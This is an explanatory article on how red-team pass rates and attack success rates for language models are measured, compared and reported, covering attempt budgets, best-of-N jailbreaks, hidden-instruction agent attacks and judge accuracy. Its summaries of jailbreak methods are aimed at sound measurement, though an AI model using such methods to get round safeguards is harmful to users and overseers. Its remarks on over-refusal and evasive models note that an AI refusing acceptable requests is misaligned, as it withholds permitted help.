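# Red-team pass rates as evidence of language model safety, and how to report them by harm category

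## What a red-team pass rate is and what people take it to show

A red-team pass rate is the percentage of trials in an adversarial test in which an AI system behaved acceptably. The systems tested are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Testers send the model requests meant to draw out something harmful, such as help with a fraud or encouragement to self-harm, and a judge decides whether each answer is acceptable. Developers now publish pass rates, sometimes to two decimal places, when they release a model.

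The term "red teaming" comes from older fields, including computer security, where it means simulating an attack on a system to find its weak points. For AI, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines it as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming methods, adopts this definition. Red teaming differs from ordinary use because the tester wants the system to misbehave. The definition doesn't require testers to report a percentage, and at first the percentage hardly mattered.

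### From finding failures to counting them

In 2016 Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after hostile users got it to post racist and sexual messages. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) wanted to catch such oversights before release, and described their method in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They had one language model write half a million questions for a chatbot, then used a classifier (a program trained to recognise offensive text) to pick out the bad replies. It flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7%. The researchers were interested in the failures themselves, which they grouped and used to identify possible repairs, such as removing examples from the training data. The percentage depended heavily on how the questions were generated. When they trained the question-writing model to provoke offensive replies, the same chatbot's rate rose above 40%, and 78% of the questions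 contained the same word, because the model had learned to repeat one kind of question that worked.

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used people instead. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, they recruited 324 crowdworkers, who produced 38,961 attacks, conversations in which they tried to make an AI assistant say harmful things. After each conversation, the worker rated their own success from 0 to 4. Measurement was now an explicit aim. The team set out to "discover, measure, and attempt to reduce" harmful outputs, and used the average ratings to compare models of different sizes and training. They left the workers to decide what counted as "harmful".

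In their tests, the hardest models to attack were those in which a filter kept the two least harmful of sixteen draft answers, and these models tended to stay harmless by being evasive. If a score counts only harm, a model that declines every request passes every trial. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore also report the over-refusal rate, which is how often their models refuse acceptable requests.

Since then, the pass rate has become central to red teaming. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed rather than the share the system withstands. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe the same shift, from qualitative information about weak points to rates that people use to rank systems. The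 older use survives as what they call an "existence proof", in which one harmful answer shows that the system can produce it, whatever the rate. Google's guidance for developers still distinguishes red teaming, which specialist teams do, from evaluation, which tests a system against a set of adversarial queries. Many published pass rates come from such evaluations, though these are commonly called red teaming too.

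### The parts of a test

Every pass rate depends on five choices the testers make. They choose the prompts, each of which represents something harmful a user might want. They choose an attack procedure, such as sending the prompt unchanged, disguising it, having a program rewrite it, or pursuing the request over a long conversation. They decide whether to test the model alone or with the instructions and filters that a product adds. They choose a judge, which may be a person but is more often a word-matching rule, a classifier or another language model. Finally, they choose a scoring rule that turns the judge's verdicts into a percentage.

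A different choice at any of these points can change the pass rate of the same model. *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford, scored models on a public set of harmful requests, first in plain form and then after an automated attack altered them. The score for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku fell from 0.913 to 0.625, on a scale where 1 is safest. The pass rate also depends on which system is tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model passed 94.67% of harmful single-message prompts through the programmers' interface with no instructions attached, and 99.53% on the consumer site claude.ai, where Anthropic places standing instructions (a "system prompt") before each conversation. Those rates amount to about 53 and 5 failures per thousand prompts.

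Suppose a tester writes 20 prompts about fraud and sends each one to a chatbot once, and the judge counts 3 answers as harmful. The other 17 pass, so the pass rate is 17/20, or 85%. The attack success rate is 3/20, or 15%. The two rates add up to 100% because both count the same 20 trials.

The two rates need not add up to 100% when they count different things. Suppose a tester sends each of the 20 prompts five times, and the judge finds 8 harmful answers among the 100, spread over 5 of the prompts. The chatbot passes on 92% of answers, but an attacker with five tries succeeds on 5 of the 20 prompts, so the attack success rate counted by goals is 25%. Both figures are correct. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that *attack* success rates often count goals despite the name, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) asks testers to state which of the two they counted. One test in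 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the stricter rule, under which the model passes only if it withstands all the attempts the attacker is given.

### Three claims that rest on the same number

A tester who measures a pass rate of 85% can use it to describe the test run, to compare the chatbot with another system or an earlier version, or to predict how the chatbot will behave once people use it. Reports easily shift from one use to the next, although each requires more evidence than the one before.

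As a description, the figure means only that on a certain day this judge accepted 17 of this chatbot's 20 answers. Most readers want to know more than that, but the description is true if the tester counted correctly. The tester only has to record the five choices, including the model's version and settings, so that readers know what the 20 trials were.

A comparison ("safer than its rival, which passed 70%") needs much more support. Both systems must have faced the same kind of prompts with the same number of tries, and the judge must be about equally accurate on each system's answers. There must be enough trials to make luck an unlikely explanation. With 20 prompts, a single changed answer moves the rate by five points. Someone must also argue that the test measures what "safer" ought to mean. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to medicine. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive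 for three years, against 40% on the old one, doctors will ask about chance, side effects and whether the patients resemble their own. They would reject the comparison if they learned that the 65% was survival after two years and the 40% was survival after three. The researchers argue that published comparisons of attack success rates regularly contain mismatches of this kind.

Even in a careful comparison, which model comes out safer can depend on the interface tested, a choice most readers would overlook. In Anthropic's results, Claude Fable 5.1 scores lower than Claude Opus 5 through the API (94.67% versus 96.34%) but higher on claude.ai (99.53% versus 98.54%).

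Using identical prompts doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between models either. For one test, OpenAI had attacking models write prompts designed to defeat its earlier models, then ran both old and new models on them. The earlier models scored lower, which OpenAI noted was to be expected because the prompts targeted them, so part of the gap reflects how the test was made.

Developers warn against some comparisons between scores. Anthropic grades its long-conversation tests with a separate rubric for each risk area and advises against comparing scores across areas. OpenAI cautions that scores from its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with current ones because its policies, graders and datasets change. But comparisons are also good publicity. OpenAI reported on its website that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its set of adversarial cybersecurity tests, compared with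 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Predicting how a model will behave after release is the most demanding use of a pass rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists three requirements for any such prediction from a test. There must be enough trials to tell a real difference from noise. The test inputs must represent what the system will receive in use. And passing must reflect something general about the model, so that a request refused in one wording does not succeed in another. Most published rates fail the second requirement by design. OpenAI built its main safety test around conversations its existing models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". If a model fails 15% of such a test, the share of real conversations that go wrong could be far lower, since most people never ask for anything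 of the kind, but an attacker who tries fifty times might have much more than a 15% chance of succeeding at least once.

Few developers explicitly draw a prediction from a pass rate, but one often appears near the result. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) states that the model presents "a low risk for malicious use", then immediately describes a test of whether it refuses to help with serious crimes. A refusal rate could be one of the grounds for that judgement, but not the only one.

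### Who publishes the rates and who relies on them

Most published pass rates come from developers, who report a model's tests and safeguards at release in a document called a system card (or model card). Developers use different names for the pass rate. Anthropic publishes a "harmless response rate" over 16 policy areas and seven languages, and OpenAI publishes a "safe completion rate".

Makers of benchmarks, which are standard tests that anyone can run on many models, also publish pass rates. Kaiyom and colleagues ran 24 models through five benchmarks covering six categories of risk, partly because each developer reported on a narrow set of tests it had chosen itself. They cautioned that their results could point to ways a model may be unsafe but could not show that any model is safe.

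Outside testers make up a third group, and much of their work is published only by the developer. The security firm Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks in which hidden instructions try to hijack an AI agent. It estimated a success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts against GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published the figures in its system card. Another firm, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts to Claude Fable 5.1, and Anthropic summarised the results without giving a rate. Kaiyom and colleagues complained that outside results are often opaque, and cited a British government institute that had published findings on five unnamed models.

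The people who rely on these numbers have seldom seen the prompts. According to Kaur, regulators have begun to treat such evaluations as the main empirical basis for oversight decisions. Anthropic lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the regimes its compliance framework addresses. Business buyers get the figures through analysts. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* called the model "measurably better behaved on the benchmarks OpenAI chose to publish", a qualification that matters to buyers. Journalists notice when the numbers are missing. After Google released a thin model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, Fortune quoted a governance expert who took the lack of details such as red-team results as a sign that Google had released the model before finishing its safety testing.

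Researchers disagree about how far people can rely on these rates. Chouldechova and colleagues hold that the evidence often fails to support the comparisons people draw from attack success rates, because the rates estimate different things or measure them badly. The abstract of *Red Teaming*, which made the same case earlier, states more bluntly that such rates "generally should not be compared across time, settings, or systems". Kaur accepts the criticism but disagrees with those who conclude from it that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. Kaur argues that one can calculate which claims a test supports from its size and the rarity of the harm, and that current tests are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the sceptics mainly criticise comparisons between rates, while Kaur mainly defends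 what a clean result can establish about one system. Neither position supports ranking two developers' models by the percentages in their separate system cards.

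## Defining exactly what the rate estimates

A tester's first task, before sending any prompts, is to write down the quantity they want to know, which statisticians call the estimand. The measured rate is an estimate of it, just as a poll of a thousand voters estimates how the whole country will vote. The tester whose chatbot passed 17 of 20 fraud prompts might present the 85% as an estimate of how often the chatbot would correctly handle any similar request sent once and in English, or of how often it would hold out against a determined fraudster who rewords the request fifty times. A report could print "85%" for either, but the 20 answers are reasonable evidence about the first quantity and almost none about the second.

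Chouldechova and colleagues argue that testers often go straight from a loose idea such as "safety" to a set of prompts, a judge and a table of rates, without defining what the rates measure. In the papers they reviewed, definitions of the attack success rate were frequently ambiguous, and the published code often left out the calculation. A tester who kept only the totals can't later recompute the rates under another definition.

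### Goals, conditions and a definition of success

Their remedy is to begin with a threat model, which in computer security describes the attacker and what the attacker wants. Theirs consists of a success criterion, a distribution of goals and a set of conditions.

The success criterion defines which answers count as harmful responses to a given request. Chouldechova and colleagues treat it as the verdict of an expert who applies the policy without error. No test has such an expert, so the tester uses a judge, whose mistakes are a separate problem from a bad definition. The distribution of goals describes which harmful things attackers ask for and how common each one is, and the prompts in the test suite represent it. The conditions cover everything else that affects the outcome, such as the attacker's access to the model, the number of tries and the settings of the system under attack. Once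 the tester has fixed all three, the estimand is the probability that an attacker working under those conditions achieves a goal drawn from that distribution.

A definition of harm can be exact but useless, like the paper's example of a test that counts an answer as harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus". More realistically, most studies of jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's refusals) equate refusal with safety, which researchers increasingly question. Sensible definitions also differ in strictness. In a new test of influence operations, Anthropic counts partial help towards a harmful outcome as a failure, even if the model stops before finishing the task. A tester who counted only finished work would pass some conversations that Anthropic fails, and so report a higher pass rate for the same model.

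A valid comparison of two rates requires what Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, meaning that it makes sense to compare the two estimands. It also requires measurement validity, meaning that each test measures its estimand. A comparison can fail because the tests, though valid, measure things too different to compare. It can also fail when the testers agree on what to measure but measure it badly, for example with prompts that don't represent the harm. Adding prompts of the same kind would not help in either case, since a larger sample only reduces the effect of chance.

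### What repeated tries do to a rate

The attempt budget, which is the number of tries the attacker gets at each goal, deserves particular care because it can move a rate from one end of the scale to the other. Suppose one try at some goal succeeds with probability p, and the outcome of one try has no effect on the next. A single try fails with probability 1 − p, so all K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The attacker needs only one success, and gets it with probability

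1 − (1 − p)^K

If p is 1%, the attacker succeeds 1% of the time with one try, 9.6% with 10, 63.4% with 100 and 98.1% with 392. The figure of 392 tries comes from a study described below. A tester could truthfully report that the model withstands this attack 99% of the time if the attacker gets one try, or 2% of the time if the attacker gets 392.

The formula holds for one prompt, but a suite's average failure rate on a single try does not determine its failure rate over several tries. The table shows three imaginary suites of 100 prompts, each with an average single-try failure rate of 2%. Each figure is the share of prompts on which the model fails at least once.

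| How the failures are spread | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 2% of the time | 2% | 18.3% | 86.7% |
| 20 prompts fail 10% of the time, the rest never | 2% | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 prompts always fail, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% |

An attacker gains nothing by retrying if the model always fails on two prompts and never on the others. But if the model occasionally fails on every prompt, a patient attacker can reach almost any goal. A tester who sends each prompt once would expect about two failures from any of these suites, and so couldn't tell them apart.

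Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this spread to predict how fast a rate will climb. They assume that the success probabilities of the individual prompts follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Over a large number of tries N, the share of goals that the attacker never achieves then shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). When α is small, many prompts are close to invulnerable and extra tries gain little. A tester who has measured the attack success rate (ASR) over n tries, and has estimated α from the same data, can extend the result to N tries:

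ASR over N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR over n tries) × (n/N)^α

Suppose an attacker achieves 60% of goals within 100 tries. The formula then gives about 84% within 1,000 tries if α is 0.4, and about 68% if α is 0.1.

Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per prompt to predict the rate over 1,000 tries. Their predictions were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of two attacks can depend on the number of tries allowed. On GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small changes to the text did worse than another attack with one try but better within 15.

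This prediction depends on assumptions that may not hold. The estimate of α applies to one combination of prompts, attack, model and judge, and may not hold for another. The assumed curve also eventually rises to 100%, which would be wrong for a suite in which 98 prompts never fail. Real tries are also seldom independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts, while one who keeps trying may lose the account because, as Anthropic notes, repeated attempts make detection more likely. Testers who can run the full budget should do so, and extrapolate only to budgets they can't run.

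### A comparison of 392 tries with one

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that depended on unequal budgets. Huang and colleagues had tested their jailbreak method against an established one on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. They reported attack success rates of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for the other, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

The established method searched for an effective addition to each prompt over 500 steps, then collected one answer. The new method collected 392 answers to each prompt, eight under each of 49 settings that control how the model picks its words. A scoring program chose the most harmful-looking answer, and the attack counted as successful if the judge found that answer harmful. The established method's rate of 0.31 therefore estimates how often a single answer is harmful, while the new method's 0.89 estimates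 roughly how often at least one of 392 answers is. With that many tries, even a prompt that works 1% of the time will almost always succeed, so the two rates give no reason to prefer either method. A fairer comparison would also give the established method 392 tries, using prompts from different steps of its search.

The team then reran the experiment with 49 answers to each prompt under every setting, to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition. On the 13B model, the single-try success rate stayed near 0.2 except under the most random settings, but the rate of at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily as the settings became more random. Randomness made many prompts less likely to succeed on any given try, but it raised others from practically no chance to a small one, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries. The average across prompts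 hardly moved while the spread changed, as it does between the rows of the table above.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition without a jailbreak. They sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 unaltered prompts from a study by Chu and colleagues, 50 times each, under a highly random sampling setting. The judge found at least one harmful answer for 83% of the prompts. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for the same model when they sent each unaltered prompt once, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries. Most of the other methods scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable. Even so, much of the apparent success of elaborate methods may have come from the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues ask anyone who presents a new jailbreak that uses this many tries to show that it beats plain repetition.

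Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these percentages don't show how 2026 systems perform. The arithmetic still applies to any model whose answers to the same prompt vary between attempts.

A rate can still be ambiguous when the number of tries is stated. Suppose a tester tries three ways of disguising a request on each of 20 prompts, and each disguise works on a different five. An attacker who can use all three succeeds on 15 of the 20 prompts, or 75%, while the best single disguise succeeds on 25%. Chouldechova and colleagues found papers using the label "Top-1" for both calculations. If the tester also picks the best disguise by its results on the same 20 prompts, the 25% will probably overstate how well it works in general, which only a fresh set of prompts would show.

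### Attempt budgets in current system cards

In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI includes the attackers' budget in its definition of the strict test mentioned earlier. Automated attackers converse with the model and adjust their approach to its answers. The model passes only if it withstands every attempt, so its score can only stay level or fall as the budget grows.

The Gray Swan rates quoted earlier from the same card, 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, also cover a whole budget of attempts, estimating the probability that at least one of 15 succeeds, averaged over the harmful behaviours in the test. In the same card, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra withstands 99.79% of hidden-instruction attacks in an OpenAI test, but this is an average over single queries. The 99.79% and 8.5% figures are not directly comparable because they cover different attacks and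 different numbers of attempts.

Gray Swan's attacks come from public competitions, one of which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. The group includes staff of Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes. On a very similar set of attacks, Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Fable 5 on 0.6% of single attempts, within 10 attempts in 4.9% of cases and within 15 in 6.5%. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, a single-attempt rate of 0.6% would grow to about 8.6% over 15 attempts. The observed 6.5% is lower, which suggests that the weakness is concentrated in some of the scenarios.

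The newer Claude Fable 5.1 has a rate of 1.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, but the two models were tested under different conditions. The tester and the budget were the same, and the attack sets were nearly equal in size (1,804 and 1,810). However, OpenAI submitted a version of its model with safeguards enabled, while Anthropic left out its protections against hidden instructions but kept its other filters on. In 23% of runs, one of those filters reacted and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over. Attacks also tend to work best on the models they were written against, so Anthropic reports only on models that were not targets. The gap may well be real, but before attributing it to the models, a reader would need to know whether GPT-6 Astra had been a target and what its safeguards did.

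Counting goals instead of attempts can reverse a ranking. Anthropic had an automated attacker make 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios in which the model operates a computer. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 (0.07%) and five against Claude Opus 5 with its reasoning mode on (0.18%). Fable 5.1's two failures were in different scenarios, while all five of Opus 5's were in the same one. Fable 5.1 therefore looks safer than Opus 5 when counting attempts but less safe when counting scenarios. Anthropic attributes the difference in attempts to noise, and with so few failures, the difference in scenarios deserves no more weight.

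An estimand defined only as "resistance to hidden instructions" is incomplete because it omits the attacker, which can decide the result. Gray Swan ran two attackers on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario. The original attacker succeeded on 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Opus 5 with reasoning on. A stronger attacker, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded on 56.87% and 90.93%, respectively. Opus 5 went from being the safer system to the less safe one, and noise can't explain the change. Anthropic describes the stronger attacker as a stress test under a highly permissive threat model, because Gray Swan trained it on the scenarios it was to attack, an advantage that real attackers typically lack.

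### Prompts that ask for nothing harmful

A test measures the wrong thing if its prompts aren't requests for the harm it is named after. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts to represent 16 kinds of use that AI companies' policies prohibit, with ten for each. Without any jailbreak, models complied with 31% to 52% of the prompts overall, and with 80% or more in some categories. These rates mean that either the models were very unsafe or many of the prompts were harmless.

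Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that some under "adult content" asked for tips on adult dating apps or an explanation of how adult websites charge subscribers. No reasonable reading of the policies would forbid these requests. They then examined each of the ten prompts on "political activities", a category Chu and colleagues had singled out because jailbreaks succeeded there more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban.

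Under the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time, complying would be a clear violation for only one of the ten prompts, borderline for seven, and no violation for two. Many of the prompts are worded as questions about whether the model *can* do something, so a simple "yes" might count as a successful attack. One prompt about campaign materials for various demographic groups doesn't mention politics, and Meta's Llama 3 treated it as a question about marketing. Llama 3 refused the one clear violation, a request for advice on targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages.

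Suppose a model did the same and answered the other nine. A judge that counts every helpful answer as a success would give it an attack success rate of 90% for political activities, even though no answer clearly violated the policy. A judge that applied the policy strictly would pass the model on the innocent prompts whatever it replied, so its pass rate would be high for reasons unrelated to safety.

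Other teams could disagree with this review. OpenAI's policy told users not to "perform or facilitate" political campaigning, and several of the borderline verdicts depend on whether general advice to a human campaigner counts as facilitating. On a broad reading of "facilitate", eight of the ten prompts might belong in the test. This potential for disagreement is a good reason to settle the success criterion first and to name the version of the policy it comes from, since OpenAI has revised the policy several times since. The same doubts apply to the 83% that plain repetition achieved on Llama 2 7B, because the team used these 160 prompts there too. That figure probably overstates how often repetition elicits actually harmful responses, but it is still useful for comparison with the jailbreaks, which were tested on the same prompts.

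Before testing, someone who knows the policy should read every prompt and note what a violating answer would contain. If fully complying with a prompt wouldn't violate the policy, the prompt belongs in a test of over-refusal. Anthropic's election test, for example, has 300 prompts that violate its usage policy and 300 that don't. It measures how often the model responds harmlessly to the violating prompts and how often it refuses the acceptable ones. This check doesn't establish whether the prompts resemble what people send to a chatbot.

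### What to fix before the first prompt

The written definition should identify the system, including the model version, its settings, any system prompt, the filters, and what happens when a filter is triggered. In the original coding test, testers sent requests to Claude Fable 5.1, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 95% of those that received a valid response. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. The 9.26% published under Fable 5.1's name is therefore a fair estimate for the combined system but a very poor one for Fable 5.1 alone. Testers have to decide which of the two they want to measure. OpenAI, for instance, runs its jailbreak tests without its production safeguards to measure the model's own resistance.

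Settings need the same care, even when they seem too obvious to record. Anthropic reports that Gray Swan had labelled some earlier runs "without thinking" although the models were reasoning before they answered. A default had changed, and the testers had not set the option explicitly.

The pass rate can also depend on how many turns the test allows. Llama 3's replies to two of the prompts on political activities counted as harmless only because the test stopped after one message. The model had asked for details, and might have written the campaign material once it had them. If the test uses conversations, the tester should record their maximum length and whether the user is a person following a script or another model that adapts.

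A rate averaged over Anthropic's seven languages, which include Arabic, Hindi and Korean, estimates a different quantity from a rate for English alone, so the definition should list the languages and their weights. Using the same procedure in each language isn't always right. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a test for toxic speech in Canada, where English and French need a common definition of toxicity but different procedures for detecting it.

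Along with the number of tries, the tester should say whether each try starts a new conversation, whether the wording changes, and whether the attacker sees earlier answers. In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, an automated attacker may call the model up to 400 times and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to take a different route. Testers might count this as one try or as hundreds.

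Finally, the tester must choose the unit of trial, which is what passes or fails. OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with policy in its simulated conversations about mental health. Anthropic reports the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout in its long-conversation tests. If a model writes 20 messages in each of ten conversations, and five of the conversations each contain one bad message, it passes on 195 of 200 messages (97.5%) but on five of ten conversations (50%).

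For the fraud test, the finished definition might read: "The probability that version 3 of the chatbot, with its production system prompt and filters on, gives usable help with a request drawn from our list of common consumer frauds, in at least one of five separate single-message conversations in English. One trial is one request with all five tries." Under this definition, the tester sends each of the 20 prompts five times and counts the prompts that drew usable help at least once.

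## Deciding which answers count as failures

The fraud test counts answers that give "usable help", so someone has to decide which answers do. One person could read the 100 answers that test produces, but a larger suite can produce tens of thousands, so testers usually have a program decide. Any judge, human or program, will sometimes be wrong, and when a system rarely fails, the judge's mistakes can outnumber the real failures.

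### What each kind of judge looks for

The simplest judge is a program that searches each answer for phrases typical of refusals. Wan and colleagues tested one that counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of 37 listed phrases. The program takes little compute and always gives the same verdict on the same answer, but it only checks whether the model used certain words. A joke or an off-topic reply counts as a successful attack. The list also contains "never" and "is not", so harmful instructions that include either phrase count as a refusal.

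Developers train safety classifiers for different tasks. Meta's Llama Guard 3 checks whether an answer is unsafe. The HarmBench classifier, which comes from a public red-teaming benchmark, checks whether the answer is a clear example of the requested content. OpenAI's moderation service computes its scores using only the answer, not the request.

Testers can also give a general-purpose language model written instructions for judging answers. Some instructions are a single line asking for a harm rating from 1 to 5, while others are long rubrics. People can apply the same instructions, but how well they judge depends on what they know. Wan and colleagues point out that an annotator who programs can tell whether a piece of code would work, but might accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible.

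A tester should separate whether the model did what the user asked from whether the output could cause harm, but these judges mix the two. A model that responds to a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates has arguably complied, but nobody would be deceived. Wan and colleagues chose their standard by severity. For requests about weapons or hacking, they counted an answer as harmful if it offered steps towards the goal, even if the steps wouldn't work. For fake news or insults, the content had to be plausibly harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of judges' accuracy, used compliance throughout, so it counted malicious code as harmful even if the code wouldn't run. The industry group MLCommons scores answers for both "legitimization" and "enablement", as Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) describe in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, and sets thresholds for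 each hazard.

In the fraud test, whether an answer is "usable" depends on the consequences it could have. A judge that checks only whether the chatbot complied would count a scam email as a failure even if it was too garbled to fool anyone.

### Eight judges on the same answers

Few researchers define harm themselves. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 (30.3%) give no definition, 23 take one from earlier work, 18 leave it to the judging model, and only five develop their own, with some overlap between these groups. In most of the papers, the people who built the dataset or the judge in effect decided what counted as a successful attack.

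To find out how much this matters, the team collected answers to 520 harmful requests from two older Meta models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, under two attacks. They ran eight judges from the reviewed papers on all 2,080 answers. The first author labelled the 1,040 answers from one attack, which searches for text to add to each request. The table shows the attack success rate on each model according to each judge, and how often the judge's verdicts differed from the human labels (48 successes and 992 failures).

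| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Successes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Word matching | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
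| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

The eight judges scored the same answers, but their rates range from 1.9% to 7.7%. They all agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers and rejected nearly all of those as failed attacks. They disagreed on the other 112, which include 39 of the 48 answers labelled as successful attacks. A judge can therefore agree with people on most answers and still be unreliable on the few that determine the rate.

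By the human labels, Llama 2 and Llama 3 are about equally vulnerable, but two of the other judges rank them in opposite orders. The HarmBench classifier rates Llama 2 as more vulnerable, mostly because the classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3. Fourteen of those misses were answers to requests for misinformation. OpenAI's moderation service rates Llama 3 as more vulnerable. It flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that the human labels count as failed attacks, and 32 of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. It flagged these refusals by mistake, because of their subject. The service also has no category for misinformation, so 23 of its 35 misses reflect a difference in definition rather than an error.

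A judge can get the total number of failures right while misclassifying individual answers. GPT-4o with the 1–5 scale flagged 48 answers, as many as the human labels did, but 16 of its flags were wrong. Its false alarms and misses cancelled out in the total, but they might not within a single harm category or on another model.

That judge's result also depends on the cut-off, the score at which an answer counts as harmful. Counting scores of 3 and above gives an attack success rate of 4.6%. Counting only the maximum score of 5, as some papers do, gives 1.3%. For the judge with the 0–10 scale, the rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% at every cut-off the researchers tried, because most of its scores were close to 0 or 10. A stricter cut-off reduces false alarms but misses more harmful answers, so a tester should choose it before seeing the results, preferably using labelled answers from outside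 the test. Changing the cut-off doesn't help if a judge's scores barely distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found a judge whose scores on one model's answers separated the two little better than chance at any cut-off.

In the study by Wan and colleagues, one person labelled the answers, using criteria the team wrote after a pilot, so some of the "misses" are differences of opinion. With only 48 successes, each judge's error rates are uncertain, and the gap that the HarmBench classifier found between the models was not statistically significant after the team allowed for the number of comparisons. The prompts were all in English and came from one dataset. The other attack, which alters the model itself so that it stops refusing, was still far more effective according to all eight judges. Choosing a different judge is most likely to change a conclusion when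 the rates are low and close together, as they often are for current models.

### Accuracy varies with the category

Garak, a widely used open-source scanner, runs many kinds of attack on a model and reports a success rate for each. Most of its built-in judges use fixed rules such as word matching. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, collected answers from three models and judged them with both Garak's own judges and the language model Grok 4.1. The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six categories.

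The researchers then had another model, GPT-5.2, check the answers in those 22 categories. Garak's judges agreed with it 72% of the time and Grok 89%, but agreement varied widely by category. On attempts to generate malware, Garak's judge agreed with GPT-5.2 21% of the time and Grok 95%. Garak's judges did better than Grok in four categories. In the "Topic" category, neither reached 60%, and Erez and colleagues suggest that low accuracy from both judges may mean the success criterion is ambiguous. A majority vote among three language models did no better than Grok alone.

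Erez and colleagues estimate that the reported rates can vary by up to ±33% depending on the judge. They derive this range from the share of answers on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed, so it describes a worst case in which all the disagreements push the rate the same way. Their reference judge is also a model, which matched a human annotator on 93% of 200 answers. Those answers cover 25 categories, or about eight each, which is too few to establish the model's accuracy in any one category. Many of Garak's categories are types of attack, such as encoding a request, rather than types of harm.

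Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) compared types of harm in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They had six language models judge the same answers in six languages and checked whether the verdicts stayed the same. The judges were fairly consistent on violence and other crimes, but much less so on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Raw agreement rates could hide this inconsistency. One judge's safety verdicts on the advice matched across languages 98.7% of the time, but only because it gave nearly every answer the same verdict. After correction for chance, its agreement was 0.09, where 1 is perfect. Another judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated most of the advice unsafe. The study had no human labels to show which judge was right.

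*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the most pessimistic result: measured against human labels, four judges performed about as well as a coin flip. Their accuracy varied with the attack, the model under test and the type of harm. However, people labelled only answers that another judge had flagged as harmful. This left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the result applies to difficult answers rather than a typical test run. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) is more encouraging. Its best judge agreed with human labels on 92.3% of answers in one dataset, and on 95.2% in another that excluded refusals.

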